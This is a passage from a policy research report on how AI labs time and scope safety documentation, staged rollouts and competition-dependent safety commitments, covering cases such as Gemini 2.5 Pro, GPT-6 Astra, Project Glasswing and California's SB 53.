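Labs often let the public use a model under a label such as "experimental" or "preview" before they declare it generally available. People can misuse the model from the first day of public access, whatever the label, so that day is the best starting point for measuring when safety documents appear. Access for testers alone should not count as the start. If a lab first launches to a few selected customers, a dataset should record both that date and the date of the wider launch.

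Some cards never appear, and leaving those releases out makes labs look quicker to publish than they are. Suppose a lab publishes one model's card on launch day and a second model's 22 days after launch, but still has not published a third model's after 100 days. Without the third model, the average lag is 11 days. Statisticians would include it as a censored observation, a value known only to exceed 100 days. The average is then unknown, but the median is 22 days.

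### The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins." Google did not publish a model card with the release, and the newsletter Transformer pointed out that the announcement did not mention safety. Google published a six-page model card on April 16, 22 days after the release.

By then, critics had accused Google of breaking its word. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed voluntary commitments to the US government and at international meetings under which Google was supposed to report on such models. Google had told Nolan and Kahn on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming." *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that, after the card came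 out, a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate."

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suggested two explanations for the delay. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. The 22-day delay is consistent with both, so it doesn't show whether the lapse was in testing or only in openness.

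In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and the exact dates of their work. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The reply did not address the complaint about timing, because UK AISI received the model only after its release.

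The lag depends heavily on which versions of the model and card a researcher uses. Google released an updated model on May 6 and updated the card on May 9. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page in an online model directory dates the general release to June 17, and Google last updated the card on June 27. A negative number in the table means the card came first.

| Clock starts | First card, April 16 | Card of May 9 | Card of June 27 |
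|---|---|---|---|
| First public access, March 25 | 22 days | 45 days | 94 days |
| Updated model, May 6 | −20 days | 3 days | 52 days |
| General availability, June 17 | −62 days | −39 days | 10 days |

Google published its first card two months before the model's general availability. Counting from general availability, however, leaves out the preceding 12 weeks, when the public was already using the model.

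Google's labels don't settle which of these dates to use, because Google changed them. The April card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), labeled the March model a "preview". The May version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), relabeled the March model "Experimental (03-25)" and labeled only the May model a preview. A rule that counted previews but ignored experimental versions would count from March under the April card and from May under the May card.

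The May card also shows why a delay can matter. Google reported that its tests had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattack assistance, which it sets well below the level it considers dangerous. In response, it planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. By May 9, the public had been able to use the March model for 45 days.

Google said it would publish a more detailed technical report only once per model family, after general availability. Nolan reports that a longer document appeared in late June. Bankston worried that publishing one report per family would leave specialized versions without their own safety results, even though further training can markedly change a model's behavior.

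### Other late and missing cards

Google was not the only lab with gaps. The table uses the first day that anyone other than testers could use each model.

| Release | First availability | System card | Documentation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Early 2025 | Published after launch | Weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None; OpenAI said it would not publish one | Censored |
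| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | By April 17, 2025 | At most 1 day |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 20, 2025 | At least 34 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | None of its own | Depends on coding |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 5, 2026 | March 5, 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | None of its own | Depends on coding |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026, as a preview | July 9, 2026, plus a separate preview card | 13 days to the main card |
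| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Start of September 2026 | September 1, 2026 | About 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 0 days |

OpenAI launched Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without a system card. It gave the publication Transformer some information about its safety testing on request, and published the card weeks later.

OpenAI justified publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1 by saying it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks in testing, though below OpenAI's limit for release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit.

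Yet OpenAI published a system card for o3 and o4-mini that same month. It faced much the same rivals with both releases, so competition alone doesn't explain the difference well. OpenAI seems to have applied a different standard to a model it considered less advanced. Researchers who study flagship and minor models together could mistake that policy for a response to competitors.

xAI gave no such reason for Grok 4. It did not answer questions about whether a card existed, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on July 17. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival lab Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless."

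xAI later published a card. The web address that the Future of Life Institute gives for it contains the date August 20, at least 34 days after the launch. The card includes results on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, which supports Hendrycks's statement that xAI had run tests but doesn't show that xAI finished them before launch. xAI also told the institute that outside testers had more than five weeks with Grok 4. If that is true, the length of testers' access suggests a careful release, even though the late card suggests a careless one.

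A reader of the GPT-5.6 entry could mistakenly record a lag of 13 days by matching the June preview with the July card, when OpenAI had written a separate card for the preview. The choice of starting date makes less difference for Astra, because its card was ready for the first customers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) identifies those customers as members of OpenAI's Daybreak program.

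Google's recent lags are harder to determine because Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, gives the date of each card's latest update. *Model cards* gives February 19, 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and October 13, 2026, for Gemini 4 Argon. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives June 27, 2025, which would give a lag of 94 days instead of 22. Archived copies of the web pages would be a better source. The table also has no 2026 releases from xAI or Meta, so it cannot show whether xAI has changed its practice since Grok 4.

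### One card for several products

*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 covered only the Thinking version, although GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for some dangerous tasks. It found the same gap for GPT-5.2 Pro.

They later added that the Pro versions are probably the ordinary model with extra software that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. OpenAI had said this about o3-pro and referred readers to the o3 card. It also wrote that results for the ordinary GPT-5 model were strong proxies for the Pro version's results. If the ordinary model's card also covers the Pro version, GPT-5.4 Pro had a card on launch day.

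OpenAI reran its biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version because the ordinary model was near a danger threshold and Pro's extra computing could raise the scores. This supports AI policy researcher Miles Brundage's argument that a system card should cover the whole system, not just the model. Few developers do this. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents in which only four have their own system cards.

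GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro have no cards of their own, but both led the Epoch Capabilities Index at some point and so affect the measured capability gap between labs. The safest approach when comparing lag with that gap is to give each Pro version its parent model's lag, mark the value as inherited, and repeat the analysis without the inherited values.

### What the cards disclose

A card published on time can still contain little information. The Future of Life Institute recorded which pages of five labs' cards discuss four kinds of dangerous-capability tests. The totals below are counts of those pages, and a page that covers two kinds of test counts toward both.

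| Subject of the tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 12 pages | 5 pages | 3 pages | 1 page | Mentioned, without methods |
| Cyberattacks | 15 pages | 9 pages | 4 pages | 2 pages | Methods outlined |
| Automated AI research | 12 pages | 9 pages | 3 pages | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deception and hidden goals | 65 pages | 6 pages | 2 pages | 2 pages | Not mentioned |

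The labs differ substantially in what they reported. Anthropic and OpenAI covered all four subjects, with results and comparisons to earlier models or human experts. Both also included work by outside groups, such as SecureBio's biology tests. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it did not explain how it ran the tests.

Page counts are a poor measure of content. Anthropic's 12 pages on biological and chemical weapons contain no chemical tests, while xAI's single page includes a chemistry benchmark. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also lists a 22-page technical report with nothing on safety evaluations. Google's 17-page model card had eight pages on severe risks and half a page on external tests, and much of the rest covered benchmark scores, hardware and training data.

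Labs also put different material in their cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of model documentation, found detailed sections on architecture and sustainability for Gemini 3, while xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attacks. Some safety information is in other documents, so a shorter card does not necessarily mean that a lab has disclosed less. Google published the methods behind its deception tests in a 45-page paper, and Anthropic described some of its safeguards in a separate report.

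Specific questions are a better way to assess a safety document than its length. The questions in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, cover whether the results come from the released version of the model or an earlier one, when the lab ran the tests, who saw the results and when, and whether the lab left any tests unreported. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final safety tests on the version they released.

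In Google's May 2025 card, the summary of dangerous-capability tests gives numerical results for the March model in three of four areas. That model scored 0.73 on a test of AI research, for example, and solved two of five challenges that required stealth. For the May model, the summary gives new results only for cyberattacks, where the model solved 13 of 28 medium challenges, up from 11. Google explained that the March results made it confident that the new model would stay below the dangerous levels in the other areas. That may be a reasonable way to handle a small update, but a reader who looked only at the card's length would not notice that most of the results came from an older model.

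The evidence does not show that system cards are generally getting thinner. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew from six pages in April 2025 to 17 and then at least 20, and Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 had at least 148. But a long card can still omit or play down findings. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes an outside review of Anthropic's June 2026 card. The reviewers found that Anthropic had played down some declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline and had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and so considered the pattern industry-wide.

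### How California's law changed the meaning of zero

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A system card with the required contents satisfies this rule. The rule applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

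Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they generally must describe what they removed and why.

The law also largely settles whether a preview counts as deployment. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving Astra to its first customers would therefore count as deployment, but giving it to an evaluator such as METR would not. If this rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and the model had been above the computing threshold, Google could not have waited until general availability to publish its safety document.

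OpenAI's reason for publishing nothing on GPT-4.1 would not be valid under the law either, because the law defines a frontier model by computing power, not benchmark rankings. Large developers still have some discretion over updates, because each describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

A lag of zero now mainly shows that a lab has followed the law. Every lab above the threshold has the same deadline, however close its rivals are. New York and Illinois have also enacted transparency laws for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Lags would probably be shorter in 2026 than in 2025 even if competition had made labs less careful. A positive lag would still be informative, because the lab would be risking a penalty to launch sooner.

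SB 53 sets no minimum testing time, number of tests or length for the summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the government power to check their claims. A lab that is short of time can therefore delay its launch or publish a thinner report on launch day. If competition still affects documentation, the effect is now more likely to appear in what the reports contain than in when they are published.

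In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

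OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyberattack capability. But the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, Astra has a documentation lag of zero but no published tier in any of the four areas. Comparing each card with the lab's own promises reveals such omissions.

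Later revisions can also show how complete a card was at launch. On September 9, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI changed the substance of a section on how the model reasons about being graded. Frequent revisions may mean a lab wrote the card in a hurry, or that it corrects its mistakes openly. To tell which, researchers would have to read the changes, which requires a published change log or an archived copy of the earlier version.

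## Staged rollouts, restricted access and delays

After a lab has tested a model and written its system card, it can still limit who gets access at first. Researchers comparing these decisions need to record how long the restriction lasts, who has access during it and what ends it. What ends the restriction often shows why it existed. If the lab waits until its partners have fixed their software, it is responding to a risk, but a lab waiting for an official's approval may have been ready to launch weeks earlier.

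Some restricted stages never end because the lab replaces the model before opening it to the public. These are censored observations, like system cards that are never published.

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion weights. It published larger versions in May and August, gave some research partners earlier access, and released the full model on November 5, after 264 days. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. But two other researchers had published their own model of the same size in August, and after that, OpenAI's delay did little to keep such a model from people who wanted to misuse it.

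### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to organizations that could use it to defend important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reports more than 40 partners.

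Anthropic's stated reason was that the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, Nolan (2026) reported. The partners would have time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one partner, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6.

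Anthropic said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, so that model's restricted stage has no end date. The public first got a model of the same class on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters on cybersecurity requests. If that release counts as the end of the restricted stage, the stage lasted 63 days.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview while its public models were behind. At the end of March, its best public model trailed OpenAI's by 3.6 points on the ECI, and the gap grew in April. Releasing Mythos Preview publicly would probably have closed the gap. In the simplest race model, a lab in that position cuts its precautions to get ahead. Anthropic still benefited somewhat commercially from the restricted release, since it could show the model to some of the world's largest technology companies.

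### The government's restrictions in June 2026

A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary process that gives the US government up to 30 days to vet a model before its broad release. A lab can run its own tests during that time, so the process might delay a launch by a month or not at all.

Ten days later, on the evening of June 12, the government acted outside that process and sent Anthropic an export control directive barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been open to everyone for three days, while Mythos 5 was available only to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to screen every user, so it disabled both models for all customers.

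The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It said government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no lab could launch a model if regulators recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind.

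On June 26, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 and Fable 5 returned the next day. The model had been offline for 19 days. This outage does not reflect caution by Anthropic, which had already chosen to release the model and had objected to withdrawing it.

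The shutdown also distorts the measure of closeness. Fable 5 led the index by 0.8 points on June 30, but no customer could use it that day. Among the models available that day, OpenAI led Anthropic by about four points, too large a gap to count as parity under the two-month threshold.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, including the flagship Sol, under restrictions on June 26. The government had asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and about 20 organizations got access. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved each organization individually and that no American lab had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. According to OpenAI's help page, the preview had no public application or waitlist and did not include ChatGPT. Quartz (2026) reported that the preview ended after 13 days, on July 9, when the administration approved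 a broad release.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. But it also wrote that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and that this uncertainty, together with Sol's greater capabilities, called for stronger safeguards and a gradual launch. It planned to use the preview to continue outside red-teaming and check whether its filters blocked legitimate work. OpenAI might therefore have chosen a short preview without the government's request, although probably not one with 20 approved customers.

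OpenAI was under competitive pressure throughout the preview. Its best public model was within a point of Fable 5, and for the last eight days Anthropic was selling Fable 5 again while OpenAI could not sell Sol widely. A researcher who attributed the whole 13 days to OpenAI would conclude that it had chosen to wait despite close competition.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after determining that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios had reported the delay by August 7, 27 days before the launch. Outsiders can't calculate the length of the delay without OpenAI's original release date.

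The restricted stage was short. It began on September 3 with the Daybreak organizations, which AFP's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as select cybersecurity and enterprise customers. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI began opening the model a day later to Business customers and to Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. However, OpenAI kept Astra's most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers and announced no end to that restriction.

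The length of a restriction can be a misleading measure of how careful a lab is. OpenAI restricted Sol for 13 days at the government's request, although it judged the model to be below the critical threshold. Astra, the first OpenAI model above that threshold, reached some ordinary subscribers after one day, but OpenAI had added tests before the launch and withheld the riskiest functions after it.

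According to Ruberry, OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, so the company thought it was delaying the strongest model available. Its rivals were close at the time. OpenAI's best public model was still just behind Fable 5, and Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced model updates in the week of Astra's launch.

The table gives each lab's position just before the restriction began, based on its best public model.

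| Model | Restricted stage | Who had access | What ended it | Whose decision | Lab's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 264 days | Research partners | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse | OpenAI | No index score |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 63 days until Fable 5; no end for the model itself | More than 40 organizations | Release of Fable 5 with filters | Anthropic | 3.6 points behind |
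| Claude Fable 5 | 19 days offline | Nobody | End of export controls | US government | 0.8 points ahead |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | About 20 organizations | Government approval | Mainly US government | 0.8 points behind a model that was offline |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 day until the first subscribers; no announced end for the strongest cyber functions | Daybreak organizations | OpenAI's own schedule | OpenAI | 0.8 points behind |

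### When a head start for defenders beats a public release

Project Glasswing assumes that defenders gain more from a powerful model if they get it before attackers do. Landolt and colleagues test this assumption with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. The lab moves first by choosing how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. It can release the model to everyone, give defenders a head start, or withhold it from both sides.

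An attacker and a defender then race to exploit or repair the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a working exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker can also discover a flaw by studying the shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises the chance that the step succeeds.

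If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker using Mythos Preview has a 31 percent chance a week of finding a flaw and a 26 percent chance of turning it into an exploit. The attacker therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation, for a single flaw and without the shortcut of studying patches, gives these averages:

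| Lab's choice | Attacker's model | Defender's model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Withheld from both | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Head start for defenders | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The defender finishes first only with a head start. A public release speeds up both sides, but it helps the attacker more, because the defender has more steps and users don't install patches any faster. In the full game, giving both sides Mythos Preview instead of the much older GPT-4o raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves defenders hardly better off.

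The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed penalty for each week it keeps the model from attackers. Landolt and colleagues set that penalty at 0.05, on a scale where an exploit against unpatched software does 1 unit of damage a week. With two flaws to repair, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, that head start improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, while the delay lowers the lab's payoff by 1.2. A larger penalty would shorten the best head start, and if the penalty were large enough, the lab would do better to release the model publicly at once.

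Anthropic chose to give defenders a head start, but one shorter than 168 days, which would have run from April 7 to September 22. Fable 5 came out on June 9, after 63 days. Its filters were meant to deny attackers the capabilities that made Mythos Preview dangerous, so the defenders' advantage may have lasted longer. A rival could also end that advantage. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software, and it released Sol to the public, with its own safeguards, 93 days after Glasswing began.

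The 168-day figure is also uncertain. With one flaw instead of two, the median best head start is 12 weeks, and most simulated values lie between 9 and 15 weeks, a range that includes both 63 and 93 days. Landolt and colleagues took the success rates from a panel of five AI personas that read benchmark results, and they warn that the game identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

Anthropic's choice also does little to confirm the game-theoretic model. A head start came out best in at least 80 percent of simulations for every new AI model examined, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public without one. Labs launched several models that, by the game's results, they should have held back.

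Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs for future work, but their payoff formula suggests how it would matter. A close rival makes waiting more expensive, because customers can go elsewhere, and less useful, because attackers may soon get a similar model from the rival. Both effects would shorten the head start, and the second could justify an earlier release even for a lab that cared only about the defenders.

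### Delays in the EU and UK

Labs sometimes launch a model in the United States before other countries. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, GovAI, an AI policy research organization, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK.

GovAI's method is a useful model for coding restricted releases. GovAI compares each model's availability in Europe with its availability in the United States, which avoids guessing when the lab could have launched. It codes app and API access separately and assigns each case a main cause, while noting that there may be others. Of 68 delays and non-releases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other factors, such as too little computing power, missing language support or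 an unfinished product.

Claude 3 Opus shows why the cause of a delay matters. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app, although European developers could use the model through the API from the start. During that time, the model was at the top of the ECI, with a tiny lead over GPT-4. A dataset with only the web app's dates would show a lab holding back its best model for ten weeks during a parity period. But Anthropic would have had little reason to give European developers immediate access if it had been worried about dangerous capabilities.

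Several patterns suggest that regulation caused the delays. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more obstacles than text models. The EU also had more delays than the UK under broadly similar laws, which GovAI attributes to stricter enforcement and slower guidance. Competition doesn't explain these differences well, because a lab faces much the same rivals in London, Paris and New York. However, GovAI had to rely on public sources to identify the causes, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulators for a delay.

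GovAI found no public release from the first five months of 2026 that any of the four companies had delayed or withheld in the EU or UK. It did find several models, including Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, that labs had given only to selected organizations. A researcher who tracked only public releases would have seen restrictions disappear and missed the new kind that labs were starting to impose.

GovAI's approach would also work for the American cases. A dataset could list the days of delay a lab chose separately from those a government imposed, with a third category for cases such as GPT-5.6, where both had reasons to wait.

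### The lag between internal and public use

The internal-to-public lag is the time from broad use inside the lab to general availability, including the restricted stage. For Mythos Preview's class of model, the lag was at least 105 days, made up of six weeks or more of internal use at Anthropic and the 63 days before Fable 5.

The most detailed outside look at Anthropic's internal models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. At that pace, a lag of a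 given number of days covers about twice as much progress as it did a year earlier.

*Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that METR's appendix lists several models Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, Model 4 scored 178.6, while the public Claude Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. If scores on that index rise about as fast as they did on Epoch AI's before the acceleration, the 4.1-point gap equals about three months of progress. At twice that pace, it equals less than two months.

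These figures show how far behind the public was, but not the lag for any one model. Measuring that would require the dates when employees began using the model and when the public got it, possibly under another name. Some models will never be released to the public. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report described a Model 2 that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company intended only for internal use.

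A long lag can reflect caution about giving the public access. A lab knows who its employees are, can monitor what they do with a model and can cut off their access within minutes. It has much less control over millions of customers, some of whom may be criminals. This explanation fits Glasswing and the limits on Astra, since in both cases the lab restricted access because of a specific danger and first gave the model to people who could reduce that danger.

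The lag can also give the lab an advantage over competitors. Its engineers work with a better model than any competitor can buy, and if AI is speeding up research as much as METR estimates, that helps them build the next one sooner. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the aim was to remove information that could accelerate other developers. The company clearly sees commercial value, or at least danger, in what rivals could learn from its internal work, but that doesn't establish that it holds back models for the same reason. It may have kept Model 2 internal simply because a better model was only weeks away.

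A lab's limits on its own employees' use of a model can help show whether it is holding the model back out of caution or for competitive advantage. METR has pointed out that testing before public release suits products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. An AI model can also do harm inside the lab, so a cautious lab would restrict its own use too, as OpenAI did with Astra and as Anthropic's new 14-day wait does in part. A lab that made the public wait for months while its engineers used the model freely would look more interested in the advantage.

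The choice of Glasswing partners also suggests that the lab was not concerned only with its lead. The partners include Amazon and Microsoft, which sell their own AI services, and Microsoft is also an investor in OpenAI. However, this evidence is limited because using a model reveals much less than seeing how the lab trained it.

The two motives also lead to different predictions about competition. If labs delay release out of caution, a close rival should shorten the delay, because the lab loses more customers each week it waits. If they delay to speed up their own research, a close rival could lengthen it, at least when using the model internally is worth more to the lab than selling it. A long delay during a parity period is therefore weak evidence of care unless the lab also restricted internal use. Even a lab that keeps its model private for safety reasons could make the race harder to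 slow, because hidden capabilities undermine restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

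## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Testing times and access windows show what a lab did, but seldom why. A lab's written safety policy can show how it plans to respond to competitors. If the policy lets the lab loosen a safeguard after a rival's release, the lab has announced in advance the response that race models predict.

These policies grew out of voluntary promises. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and publicly report the models' capabilities and limitations. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025. Nine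 of the policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta included both, while xAI's included only conditions for halting deployment.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025 version) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model has High capability in one of these areas if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical capability if it could create new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have such safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

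The exception lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another lab has developed or released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other lab's and share information to show that they are. OpenAI reasons that a rival's poorly protected system would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

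OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival's release. The framework itself also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released, so OpenAI could respond to a model the public has never seen.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and one of its criteria is the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore lower the standard without OpenAI invoking the exception, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this criterion changes the outcome.

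Experts disagreed about OpenAI's update to its Preparedness Framework, Fortune (2025) reported. Some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. But OpenAI had previously set a firmer limit, saying it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment."

OpenAI is not known to have announced any reduction under the clause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company called for stronger safeguards when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. That decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a careless rival reached that level first, because Anthropic had already put safeguards on its own strongest models.

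The clause may also have changed. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. By August 2026 it was rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Astra announcement still linked to the April 2025 update.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training temporarily if it was developing models faster than it could follow the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

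An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out three situations in which competitors' behavior affects its obligations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
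| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' risk reduction, with a delay if necessary |
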